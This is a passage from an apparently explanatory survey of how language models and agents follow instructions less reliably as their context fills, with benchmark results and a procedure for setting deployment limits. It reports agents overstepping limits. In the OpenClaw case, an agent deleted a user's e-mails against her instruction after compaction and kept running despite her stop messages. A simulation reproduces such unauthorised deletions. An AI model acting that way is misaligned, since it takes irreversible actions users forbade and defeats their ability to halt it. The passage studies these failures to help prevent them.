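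Some failures occur because models have trouble finding rules that they could otherwise follow. In a 2024 test that Kutomanov describes, models received up to six formatting rules spread over a conversation of up to 20 turns. Repeating all the rules at the end raised the share they followed by 22 percentage points on average. In a 2026 study by Mittal, models followed formatting rules less often when they also had other work to do, such as a chain of arithmetic problems. Repeating the rules at the end brought compliance back to 90% or more in many cases. The rules could also make models worse at the other work. One model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 93% to 27% when it also had to follow a formatting rule.

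### Instruction capacity: a limit measured in rules

Kutomanov tried to measure the load more precisely by making all the rules equally simple and independent. Each rule tells the model to replace one word with another throughout a meaningless text, such as "river" with "stone". Every word is a single token, and a program computes the correct output at every position. Each place where a rule applies is a separate trial with a right or wrong result.

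Kutomanov fitted a statistical model to these trials that predicts the probability of a correct replacement from the length of the text, the position of the word, the share of words to replace, the number of rules and the place of the rule in the list. Solving the model for a chosen success rate gives the instruction capacity, as with the fitted success curves described earlier. Because the model includes the other four factors, it separates the effect of more rules on this limit from the effect of more text.

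The only published measurement is of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so it serves as a demonstration of the method. It took 2,958 requests and 642,430 trials. At a success rate of 95%, the model's capacity was about 37 to 38 rules, but only about 18 to 19 when it had to replace every word in the text.

At a 95% success rate, the average request, with about 217 trials, would still contain about 11 errors. Results within one answer are also correlated, because some requests are harder than others. Kutomanov includes this variation in the uncertainty, which would otherwise look too small. The main weakness is that real rules, unlike the ones tested, have meanings, vary in difficulty and sometimes conflict. Kutomanov hopes to use the method to convert an ordinary prompt into an equivalent number of simple rules. Until someone tests that conversion, 37 can't be assumed to be a safe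 number of rules for a customer-service prompt.

### Keeping to instructions in long answers

Writing a long answer is itself demanding, because the model has to keep following the instructions as its text grows. Two benchmarks from 2024, both named LongGenBench, tested this. The one by Wu and colleagues, which Kutomanov also reviews, required models to write 16,000 or 32,000 tokens and include particular content at particular places. The models departed noticeably from the instructions after about 4,000 tokens. In answers of 16,000 tokens, Qwen2 72B met 24% of the requirements to put content at a particular place. It wrote 94% of the required parts at that length and 66% at 32,000 tokens. About 45% of long answers degenerated into repetition.

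Long answers often come with long inputs, so either could explain a drop in performance. The other benchmark, *LongGenBench* (2024), separated them by giving models the same kind of long input but asking for a short answer. The results suggested that writing the long output was the main difficulty. Input length can still matter. *LongWeave* (2025), which tests tasks such as writing news articles from source material, links declines in scores to longer inputs. Qwen-long, for example, scored 49.5 at a length of 1K tokens and 29.8 at 8K.

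Newer tests have found the same problem in later models. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) asked models for documents of 5 to 500 sections, some of which had to meet a special requirement. Most models followed the requirements in short documents, but the number of correct sections stopped rising once documents were longer than 100 sections. In the longest documents, 100 sections had a requirement, and no model got more than 40 of them right. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 wrote fewer correct sections in a 500-section document than in a 200-section one. As with DETR's grid of pictures, the larger task reduced the number of correct results as well as the percentage.

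A model's stated output limit is a poor guide to how much it will write. *LIFEBench* (2025) asked 16 models for texts of exactly 16,384 or 32,768 words, lengths within most of the models' stated limits. None scored above 30 for meeting the target length, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B scored above 10. Gemini 4 Argon can now write a million tokens in one answer, about twenty times the longer target, so even good results at 32,768 words would not show that models still follow instructions at that length.

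## Agents and products that fill their context

An agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It chooses an action, such as a web search or a command, reads the result and chooses the next action. Software adds each result to the context, so the window fills as the agent works, and nobody sets the input's length in advance. Researchers prepared the input in most of the experiments described so far, but an agent influences what it reads. If it stops searching too soon, the evidence it needs may never enter the window.

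### The same tasks with more material

In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) tested agents on 15 office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and e-mails and entering them in a spreadsheet. The agents worked with local imitations of services such as Google Calendar and BigQuery. The instructions for each task stayed the same while software varied the number of courses, e-mails or products. The researchers measured the material by the number of tokens in all the tool results an agent would need to read, and set it to seven sizes from 8K to 256K. At each size, they ran five versions of each task, for a total of 75 runs. A script checked the final spreadsheet or database and marked each run as right or wrong.

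| Model | Context window | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning) | 400K | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 130K | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash gives the clearest evidence of a decline well before the limit. With 128K tokens of material, its average session was about 101,000 tokens long, or about a tenth of its context window, yet its accuracy was only a third of its accuracy at 8K. Claude's decline is harder to interpret. Its average session at 128K came to 433,000 tokens, more than twice its window, so the test software had to cut the earliest text. Its low scores at 128K and 256K therefore reflect both a decline in accuracy as the window fills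 and the loss of text that didn't fit.

The paper's average for Claude, 68.1%, also hides part of its decline because it leaves out the score at 256K, which the other models' averages include. Over all seven sizes, Claude averages 60.5%, which cuts its lead over GPT-5.2 from 17 points to 9.

Zeng and colleagues read the sessions to see what went wrong. One agent had to find all the products in a shop that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. Another ignored an instruction to keep a file's column names. A third correctly read a machine's vibration value as 1.61 but later wrote it as 2.46. For most models, the number of tool calls stopped rising once the material reached about 96K tokens, so they read a smaller share of it as it grew further.

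More material also made the tasks larger. A spreadsheet for many courses has more rows to fill in, and a single wrong row fails the whole run. As in Roig's document test, length alone may therefore not explain the decline. The models date from 2025, so the percentages are not estimates for current models.

### Searches that end before the window is full

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report, as their main finding, that models stop too soon. They gave four open-weight models, with windows of about 200K to 256K tokens, questions that take many web searches to answer. They sorted the outcomes by whether the answer was right and by how the session ended. A model could answer confidently, answer while admitting that it had not checked everything, give up, or reach the 100-turn limit or the end of its window without answering.

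In short sessions, models were confident in most of their wrong answers. As sessions grew, but long before the context window was full, accuracy dropped sharply, and models increasingly gave up or gave wrong answers they were unsure of. On 100 questions from BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, GLM 4.7 gave up or gave an unsure wrong answer in 58.2% of its sessions.

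Harder questions also take longer, so Xia and colleagues ran every question five times to see whether models gave up or gave unsure wrong answers only on the hard ones. These endings were common among the failures even on questions that a model usually got right, so models sometimes failed this way on questions they were capable of answering. A session was more likely to end this way if it had more failed attempts than others of similar length, or if it was longer than others with a similar share of failed attempts. Telling the model to keep searching hardly helped, reducing GLM 4.7's rate of such endings from 58.2% to 57.8%.

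Shortening the context helped more. In the version below, GLM 4.7 summarised its work each time the session reached 32K tokens. The last row is 100% minus the other rows.

| Outcome on BrowseComp | Full context | Summary at 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 33.8% | 49.0% |
| Gave up, or wrong and unsure | 58.2% | 1.4% |
| No answer by the limit | 0.0% | 41.6% |
| Wrong and confident | 8.0% | 8.0% |

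With summaries, agents almost never gave up early, but only about a quarter of the sessions that would have ended that way reached a right answer. The rest ran out of turns, and the average number of tool calls rose from 27.7 to 62.8. Xia and colleagues therefore regard such methods mainly as a way to get a model to do more work. A customer who pays per search would have to decide whether 15 more right answers per 100 questions are worth the cost.

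The best method depended on the model. One method passed parts of the search to sub-agents, which have their own contexts and return only a summary. Of the seven methods tested, it gave Qwen3.5 397B its highest average accuracy, 64.9%. It gave GLM 4.7 its lowest, 57.5%, though that was still above the 51.8% GLM 4.7 scored with no method. Xia and colleagues left out commercial models because developers usually encrypt these models' reasoning, which made it impossible to sort the outcomes.

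### Bug fixes from a single long input

*The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using models on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. In the first, an agent looked through the code and tried out changes step by step. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 31% of the problems this way, and DeepSeek R1 30.3%. The sessions rarely exceeded 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, so a good score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a model handles long inputs well. Failed sessions were longer on average, but Raju and colleagues point out that harder bugs could explain this.

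In the second, the model received 64K tokens of code, including every file that needed changing, and had to write the whole correction in one answer. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B solved 7% of the problems and GPT-5-nano solved none. Many corrections had wrong line numbers or referred to files that did not exist.

Raju and colleagues didn't test one-shot corrections from a short input, so their results don't establish their conclusion that the long input exceeded what the models could use. An agent can run the code, see an error and try again, whereas a one-shot answer fails if a line number is off. GPT-5-nano, the only model tested both ways, might have solved few problems in one shot even with 5K tokens of code. The 7% does show that this way of using the model is unreliable, whatever the reason.

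*LongCodeBench* (2025) is better suited to the question. It contains 100 bug fixes at each of six input lengths from 32K to 1M tokens, padded with randomly chosen files from the same project. According to Raju and colleagues, open models solved less than 10% of its problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model tested, solved 22%.

### Instructions over 50 turns

Conversations with people also fill the context, usually more slowly. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each to test 11 models. In each conversation, a simulated user asked everyday questions, and an AI judge checked whether every answer followed all the instructions then in force. The instructions came from real conversations and included only those that apply to almost any request, such as a ban on pronouns.

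| When the user gives instructions | Average fall in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50 |
|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% |
| Three at the start | 38% |
| One at the start, two more added later | 63% |
| A random mixture of additions and replacements | 27% |

The 63% figure overstates the effect of a long conversation, because the user had given only one instruction at turn 1 but three by turn 50. Starting with three instructions gives a fairer comparison, although accuracy also started lower in that condition. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model in the test, lost at most 12% with a single instruction and 25% with three.

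When the user replaced an instruction with a new one, accuracy returned to about its level at the first turn, even at turn 41. Accuracy therefore depended more on how long ago the user had given the instruction than on the length of the conversation, although it fell faster after each replacement than it had at the start. Repeating an instruction that still applies may have a similar benefit, which agrees with the experiments on repeated formatting rules in the previous section.

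In a check on answers with known results, the AI judge wrongly rejected 11.5% of those that followed the instruction, so true accuracy was probably somewhat higher than reported. These errors should affect early and late turns about equally. The test software also dropped old turns whenever a conversation outgrew a model's context window, so the instruction itself might have been dropped for models with small windows.

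### How an instruction drops out of a session

Suppose an agent has a context window of 200K tokens, and its user begins with "List the invoices we should cancel, but don't cancel any until I approve". The agent then reads files of about 10K tokens each, so the window is full after about 20 files.

Truncation would remove the user's message first. The agent would still have its most recent files and its own notes on which invoices look wrong. It could reopen a file if it needed to, as Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 often did in LOCA-bench after losing earlier results. But the user's instruction exists only in the conversation, and an agent that has lost it has no reason to ask for it. Silent truncation in commercial products is hard to document from the outside, since the agent's behavior looks the same whether the software removed an instruction or the model failed to follow it.

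Compaction replaces earlier text with a summary. A model reads the whole session and decides what to keep, usually with a prompt to include the goal, the state of the work and the next steps. A user's instruction such as "Don't cancel any until I approve" is none of these, so the model may leave it out and write only that the agent is cancelling faulty invoices. The next summary is based on the first, so a missing rule can return only if the user repeats it or a copy exists elsewhere.

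### How often summaries keep a rule

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, measured how often this happens. They inserted a rule at the start of a session of about 100K tokens, had a model summarise the session and checked whether the rule was in the summary. On average, 17% of the rules survived. GPT-5.4-mini, which worked on sessions of 220K tokens, kept between 6.7% and 98% depending on the type of session. Retention fell as sessions grew. On one set of agent sessions, it was about 90% at 10K tokens and declined steadily up to 100K, while the summaries stayed about the same length.

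These sessions were partly artificial. Wang and colleagues had joined unrelated conversations, so a rule in the first one might reasonably seem out of date by the end. They also tested 126 real rules that programmers had written in bug reports, with the coding sessions that followed. No method kept more than 28.6% of these rules.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents had to rebuild an existing program and were forbidden to copy it, wrap it or use the internet. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Retention was better with larger models and more prominent rules.

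The first compaction removed a third of the rules, but later ones removed only about 7% of the remaining rules each, on average. About a third of the rules survived ten compactions, whereas less than 2% would have survived if every compaction had removed a third of those remaining. A rule that the first summary repeats probably has a good chance of being copied into the next. The 7% is a rough figure because sessions that need ten compactions may differ from those that need only one.

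In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Yet compacting a session into a summary more often hardly changed task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of 1M tokens. Salle and colleagues triggered compaction at session lengths from 160K to 380K tokens, which led to as many as 28 compactions per session at the shortest length and about one at the longest. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a window of 400K, did worse with early compaction, scoring 0.38 on a test of reproducing research papers when it began at 160K and about 0.60 when it began at 260K or later.

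Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to how benchmarks work. The goal never changes, no user intervenes, and the agent's files stay on disk, so it can reread most of what the summary leaves out. A high benchmark score after compaction is therefore weak evidence that an agent will still respect a user's wishes. The study is also small, with two runs for each of three papers and two programs per setting, so it could have missed moderate changes.

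### Notes, stored history and other alternatives

In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that a compaction can leave out why a repair failed, and introduces an alternative for Codex, its coding agent. Astra can keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next, instead of repeatedly compressing everything into one summary. Earlier windows remain searchable, so the agent can look up a requirement or test result missing from its notes. OpenAI described the feature as experimental in September 2026 and planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks. The announcement includes no test of how well the feature works.

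In the nearest independent test, one of the methods Salle and colleagues tried, software saved the full session to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. In principle nothing was lost, but no model did clearly better than with an ordinary summary. On the research-paper test, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. This doesn't settle how well OpenAI's feature works, because Astra is a newer model and has notes and a search function instead of one large file. But with any stored history, an agent has to suspect that something is missing before it will look, so it is more likely to search for a failed test result than for a rule it no longer knows about.

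LOCA-bench compared a wider range of methods, all with 128K tokens of material.

| Method | DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 21.3% | 38.7% |
| Deleting old tool results | 12.0% | 24.0% | 40.0% |
| Compaction | 13.3% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| Memory files the agent can edit | 8.0% | 30.7% | 44.0% |
| Calling tools from a program | 24.0% | 30.7% | 49.3% |

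Each score comes from 75 runs, so a difference of 2 or 3 points is only two runs. The last method did well with every model. The agent writes a short program that calls the tools, goes through all the pages of results and returns only the final answer, so most of the material never enters the context. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 34.0% to 40.0% with this method, and to 49.3% with Anthropic's own version of it. The same model scored only 26.7% in Anthropic's more elaborate ready-made agent framework, partly because it started sub-agents without giving them the tools they needed.

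### The deleted e-mails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, reported that her OpenClaw agent had begun clearing out her inbox without permission. OpenClaw is open-source software that connects a language model to a user's accounts. In posts reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Yue wrote that she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she wrote that the agent then "lost my original instruction".

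Screenshots from 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm show Yue telling the agent to stop while it kept running commands. She had to go to the computer it was running on and shut it down. The Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes the agent's own account that it had moved hundreds of messages to the trash or the archive. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) more cautiously describes the case as an attempted deletion that Yue reported.

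All these accounts rely on Yue's posts and screenshots, which are good evidence that the agent acted against her instruction but weaker evidence of why it did. Yue herself was not sure she had the whole explanation. When another user suggested that standing orders to be proactive were the cause, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

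When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question restated the rule in full, so the agent could have given this answer whether or not it had lost the rule. The ignored stop messages are a bigger problem for the explanation. Yue sent them after the deletions had begun, so an earlier compaction can't have removed them, and something else must have kept them from taking effect. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* mentions readers who pointed out that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", which Yue's longer messages may not have triggered.

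A single case like this can show that a failure happens outside the laboratory and what harm it does, but not how often it happens or whether the agent would have behaved differently without compaction. Wang and colleagues therefore recreated the situation with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and a simulated inbox. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted a message before compaction. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete anything, and the agent deleted messages in 30 of the sessions.

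The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted messages in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%), which makes Yue's explanation plausible. But when the user repeated the rule right after compaction, the agent still deleted messages in 13 sessions, so losing the rule is not the only problem. In one session the paper describes, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out. The 100 sessions came from only 20 random starting points, each with five versions of the last message, so the percentages are less certain than the number of sessions suggests.

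Tom's Hardware explains that Yue's rule was in the chat, not in OpenClaw's memory file, whose contents survive compaction. After the incident, the agent wrote the rule into that file. Wang and colleagues tested a similar remedy, in which separate software collects the user's rules and adds them to each summary. This preserved over 90% of the rules, compared with the average of 17% without the software.

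### Safe behaviour in long sessions

Safety tests often use short inputs, but a rule can lose its effect in a long session even while it remains in the context. *Governance Decay* (2026), a study of safety rules and compaction, cites experiments by Gamage in which models became less likely to obey prohibitions as conversations grew longer. Gamage attributed this to attention being spread over more text. The paper also cites work by Hadeliya and colleagues, who found that agents with long contexts did not refuse requests consistently.

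Compaction causes a different problem, because it can remove the rule altogether. *Governance Decay* points out that many safeguards rely on the rule being present when the agent makes a decision, and proposes keeping a copy that compaction can't alter. This would help with a user's or company's rules, which exist only as text. Refusals that a developer has trained into a model are part of its parameters, so compaction can't delete them. If those refusals become unreliable in long contexts, the remedy has to come from training, shorter sessions or checks outside the model.

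Developers rarely publish the figures needed to judge how serious this is. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4% on an internal computer-use safety test, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol (lower is better). The same announcement breaks down Astra's retrieval scores by input length but gives only one score for each safety test. Customers can therefore see how well the model finds a passage among 800,000 tokens, but not whether it behaves as safely in a session of that length as in a short one.

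## Choosing an operating limit for deployment

A deployer, meaning the organisation that puts a model to use, can set an operating limit well below the capacity limit and handle larger inputs in some other way. Published scores help to shortlist models, but the right limit depends on the deployer's own documents, task and tolerance for errors. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Record the sizes of real inputs for at least a month and divide them into bins.
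2. Test the model on the real task in each bin, with the kinds of competing text that real inputs contain.
3. Decide what error rate is tolerable.
4. Starting with the smallest bin, approve each bin whose error rate is below that level with 95% confidence, and stop at the first one that fails. The upper end of the last approved bin is the operating limit.
5. Choose what happens to inputs above the limit, and test that option too.

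### Describing the inputs and testing the real task

The record should cover everything that counts toward the context window, not just the documents. A single month can miss seasonal peaks, such as those from annual accounts. If the main load is the number of items or instructions, the same procedure works with bins based on that number.

Results from one setting often fail to carry over to another, even within one company. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes a configuration change tested on three deployments at the software company EPAM Systems. The change raised the accuracy of sorting users' requests by 4.6 points in the first, lowered it by 3.4 points in the second and had no effect in the third.

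A system's own reports of success can be too optimistic. When one study checked 216 pieces of converted database code against a real database, only 108 were demonstrably correct. AI judges can also be inconsistent, and one changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items even at a temperature of 0. Tests should therefore compare answers with known results where the task allows it.

There may be too few real documents in the top length bins for a test. A deployer can build more by adding text to shorter documents, preferably text that would accompany them in practice, such as earlier drafts and correspondence. Neutral filler could make the limit look too high, while dozens of contradictory passages without dates could make it look too low. Several questions about one document provide less evidence than the same number about different documents, because whatever causes one wrong answer may cause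 others.

Accuracy per bin with a fixed threshold is the best of the conditional metrics described earlier for choosing an operating limit, because a deployer is responsible for every error, however well the model does on short inputs.

### A document service with four bins

Suppose a company uses a model with a 1M-token window to extract payment terms from 10,000 contracts a month. The figures in this table are invented, and the last two columns assume that mistakes in longer contracts cost more.

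| Length (tokens) | Documents a month | Accuracy | Errors | Loss per error | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 32K | 8,000 | 98% | 160 | €50 | €8,000 |
| 32K to 128K | 1,500 | 94% | 90 | €50 | €4,500 |
| 128K to 512K | 400 | 80% | 80 | €500 | €40,000 |
| 512K to 1M | 100 | 40% | 60 | €5,000 | €300,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 96.1% | 390 | | €352,500 |

The average accuracy of 96.1% easily meets a 10% error tolerance, but the longest 1% of documents account for 60 of the 390 errors, or about 15%. If the company applies the tolerance to each bin, the first two pass with error rates of 2% and 6%, and the other two fail with 20% and 60%. The operating limit is then 128K tokens, a utilisation of about 0.13. The model still handles 95% of the documents, with 97.4% accuracy.

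The limit matters far more if long documents are also high-stakes. Using the losses in the table, the top bin causes 85% of the total loss, and the limit prevents up to €340,000 of losses a month. That would justify spending up to €680 per document on an alternative for the 500 excluded documents, if the alternative made no mistakes. If every error cost €50, the limit would prevent €7,000 of losses, and the alternative would have to cost less than €14 per document.

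A single tolerance for all bins can also be too lenient where errors are expensive. At a 10% error rate, errors would cost an average of €500 per document in the top bin, compared with €1 in the smallest. A deployer can avoid this by setting a lower maximum error rate for the costlier bins, or by limiting the expected loss per document instead.

### How many test documents each bin needs

The example treats the accuracies as known, but a test only estimates them. The approximate margin of error given earlier does not work for a test without errors, because it would be zero. An exact calculation starts from the probability of getting n right answers in a row, which is (1 − e)^n if the true error rate is e. The largest error rate that the test leaves possible at 95% confidence is the value of e at which

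(1 − e)^n = 0.05

If a model completes 100 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3%. For n trials without a failure, the limit is approximately 3 ÷ n, so showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 such trials. A single failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no error | Trials needed with one error |
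|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

In the document service, a test of the second bin with 100 documents might well produce 6 errors. The true error rate could then be as high as 11.5%, so the bin would fail the 10% standard. With 12 errors in 200 documents, the upper bound is about 9.6%, so the bin would pass. A test that is too small therefore tends to set the limit too low, which costs money but is safer than setting it too high.

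Testing the bins from smallest to largest and stopping at the first failure keeps the probability of wrongly approving any bin at 5% or less. If the deployer instead tested every bin and picked the largest that passed, an unreliable model would have several chances to pass by luck.

### Agents that work in many steps

For an agent, the tolerance should apply to the whole task, because one wrong step can spoil the result. Suppose a task takes 50 steps. The agent gets each of the first 40 right 99.9% of the time, and each of the last 10, when its context is nearly full, 97% of the time. If errors are independent and the agent can't repair them, the probability that all the steps succeed is

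0.999^40 × 0.97^10 = 0.961 × 0.737 = 0.71

If all 50 steps worked 99.9% of the time, 95% of the tasks would succeed. An error rate of 3% would be acceptable for a single document in the example above, but here the ten steps with that error rate cause most of the failures. For 90% of the tasks to succeed, every step would have to work about 99.8% of the time.

Real errors are not independent. An agent that runs code and sees an error message can often correct itself, while one that copies a wrong number may repeat it in every later step. Testing complete tasks avoids assuming that errors are independent, and it requires no more work. A run of 29 complete tasks without a failure meets the 10% standard and contains 1,450 steps, about as many as testing the steps separately would require.

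One remedy is to start a new session before the context fills up. If the handover to the new session worked 95% of the time and each step then succeeded 99.9% of the time, the task would succeed about 90% of the time. The handover needs its own test, because summaries often drop users' instructions.

### Options above the limit

A deployer has five main ways of dealing with an input that exceeds the limit.

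| Option | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Split the input | A full read of the text, plus a step to merge the results | The answer depends on links between the parts |
| Retrieve relevant passages | Building and maintaining a search index | The search misses the evidence |
| Compact the input | A full read of the text to summarise it | The summary leaves out something important |
| Use another model | Possibly a higher price, and a second set of tests | The other model may also decline with length |
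| Hand over to a person | Staff time and delay | People make mistakes too |

Whichever option the deployer chooses has to be more accurate than the model would be on the same documents. In the document service, an alternative with 65% accuracy would improve results in the top bin, where the model's accuracy is 40%, but worsen them in the third bin, where the model's accuracy is 80%.

**Splitting the input.** Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, attribute the possible losses to three causes: no worker sees the whole text, the final step merges the partial results badly, and the workers make mistakes in their own parts. Each loss leaves a share of the score, and these shares multiply. If they are 95%, 97% and 90%, the system keeps 83% of the ideal score.

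Xu and colleagues show that if a single model's loss grows faster than linearly with input length, while the loss per part stays constant, then splitting the input into parts must give better results once the input is long enough. They tested five models from 2024 on six tasks with 128K tokens. Splitting made little difference when a model had to look up one value. It helped with finding a number by its rank, answering questions and summarising. It did badly at identifying characters in a film script, where clues are spread over the whole text.

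The instructions for each part matter too. To find the second-smallest number in a long list, every worker has to return the two smallest numbers in its part, because the two smallest in the whole list could be in the same part. Choosing the size of the parts takes only a small test. Ten sample documents per size were enough for Xu and colleagues to find a size that scored within 0.01 of the best possible in all six cases they report, but three were often too few.

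Splitting can also make a smaller model sufficient. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 textbook-style survey, cites an experiment in which GPT-5-mini divided long inputs and called itself on the parts. It outperformed GPT-5 reading the same inputs in one pass, at a lower cost per question.

Using search to select a few passages costs much less than giving a model the full text, but it often reduces accuracy. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models on 162 questions about three factory machine manuals. The models answered 73.1% correctly when given all three manuals and 65.4% when given a few passages selected by meaning. Providing the full manuals cost 26 times as much per question. Keyword search was less accurate than search by meaning for both models.

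Retrieving more passages does not reliably solve the problem. Du and colleagues cite several studies in which performance levelled off or fell as more documents were added to the context.

Letting a model search a text repeatedly works better than a single search. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,124 questions about 103 novels, some of them close to 1M tokens long. In one method, a search returned the three best 512-token passages. In another, the model could search up to eight times. On novels that fitted into their windows, models given the full text scored on average 10.9 points higher than with the single search, but only 4.4 points higher than with repeated searches. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and most of them, with the main exception of Gemini 2.5 Pro, still had trouble with very long texts.

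Reviews of these comparisons disagree about whether retrieval or reading the full text is better overall, and *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) calls the recent literature contradictory. Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. According to *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025), full text works better when the evidence is spread evenly over many documents, and retrieval works better when the evidence is sparse and the search is accurate. A deployer can also combine the two. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes systems that try retrieval first and read the full text only when a question needs it. For inputs above an operating limit, the second stage should be an option that has passed its own test.

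Compacting the input can both save money and raise accuracy for agents that search the web. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a compaction method with three open models on samples of 150 search questions. Compared with no compaction, accuracy rose by 5.3 to 9.2 points and the cost per question fell by 33% to 67%. Compaction takes extra model calls, but each later call processes less text. All three models improved, though with 150 questions, gains of this size are uncertain for any one model.

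The choice of summarising model can account for most of the difference in cost between agents. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), an agent that used Qwen3-Coder to write its summaries cost nearly 15 times as much as one that answered with GPT-5 and summarised with the much smaller GPT-5-nano. In a check on 20 questions, GPT-5-nano's summaries were about as useful as GPT-5's, but a sample that small could miss a considerable difference.

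For documents, the cost also depends on how often people ask about the same text. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Efficiency Frontier*, spread the cost of preparing a text over the N questions that use it:

tokens per question = tokens to answer it + tokens to prepare the text ÷ N

If compressing a 600K-token archive to 60K uses 600K tokens, answering a single question uses 660K in total, more than reading the full archive. Over ten questions, the average falls to 120K per question, a fifth of the full archive. In tests with GPT-5.4 mini on 5,000 questions, Shen and colleagues found that retrieval suited one-off questions and that compression became more attractive when the compressed text was reused. Those questions came with only a few paragraphs of text, so we can infer little from the results about how much a summary of a 600K-token archive would leave out.

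Operators can send only the large inputs to a second model, so that a higher price applies to a small part of the work. Roig found a range of 72 points in overall accuracy among the 35 models he tested on documents, and a model's family predicted its resistance to fabrication better than its size did. If the first model invents answers, a larger one from the same family may therefore be a poor replacement.

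**Handing over to a person** is the obvious choice for rare documents with high stakes. In the document service, a lawyer's assistant who takes one hour per document at €60 could check the 100 longest ones for €6,000 a month. If 5% of the results were still wrong, the errors would cost €25,000, bringing the total to €31,000, about a tenth of the loss caused by the model. Checking the 400 documents in the third bin would cost €24,000 a month, and the model's errors there cause €40,000 of losses, so splitting the documents or using a better model might be cheaper. The 5% is an assumption, and a deployer should test people's work on long documents as it tests the model's.

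### Monitoring utilisation and retesting

Once the service is running, the software should log the size and utilisation of every input, and whether it truncated or compacted anything. It should apply the limit before it calls the model. Developers' tools for counting tokens make it easy to measure inputs. A growing share of inputs just below the limit is an early sign that the work is changing.

Checking accuracy takes more effort. Auditing an equal number of documents from each bin gives more information about the bins near the limit than auditing a random sample. Of 200 random documents from the example, about 160 would come from the bin for the smallest documents and only two from the bin for the largest. If the second bin's true error rate is still 6%, an audit of 50 of its documents will find three errors on average and eight or more only about once in a hundred audits, so eight errors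 would justify an investigation.

Every change of model, even an upgrade, requires a new test. Retrieval scores dropped from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, so upgrading could have made an existing limit unsafe for work that resembles that test. Deployers should specify a dated version of a model where the developer offers one, because a general product name can later refer to a different version. Hamilton and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4-mini, using the version from 17 March 2026.

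A model's error rate can also depend on the platform it runs on. Roig found that accuracy at 32K tokens differed by less than one point between two makes of processor for most models. But DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate was 14.4% on one platform and 6.4% to 8.4% on the other at the same settings. He suspects that the two platforms ran different versions of the serving software. A short test after each software update would catch a change of that size.

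Grynets and colleagues store each result with the test data version and configuration, and their system blocks comparisons between results obtained under different conditions. This prevents the common mistake of crediting a new model for a better score when the test has also become easier. Testing can be expensive, however. In one of their applications, 1,802 calls to AI judges cost more than twice as much as the work they were judging.

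### Derating and operational design domains

Engineers have long derated components, which means running them below their rated maximum so that they fail less often. A designer might, for example, put no more than 25 volts on a capacitor rated for 50. Limiting a model with a 1M-token window to 128K tokens applies the same idea.

Derating factors for electronic parts are based on long records of how failures vary with measurable stresses such as voltage and temperature. No comparable record supports a general factor for language models. The advice to use only 40% of the context window came from a flawed analysis of a single model, and the right figure for the document service is 13%. Competing text also puts stress on a model, and token counts don't measure it.

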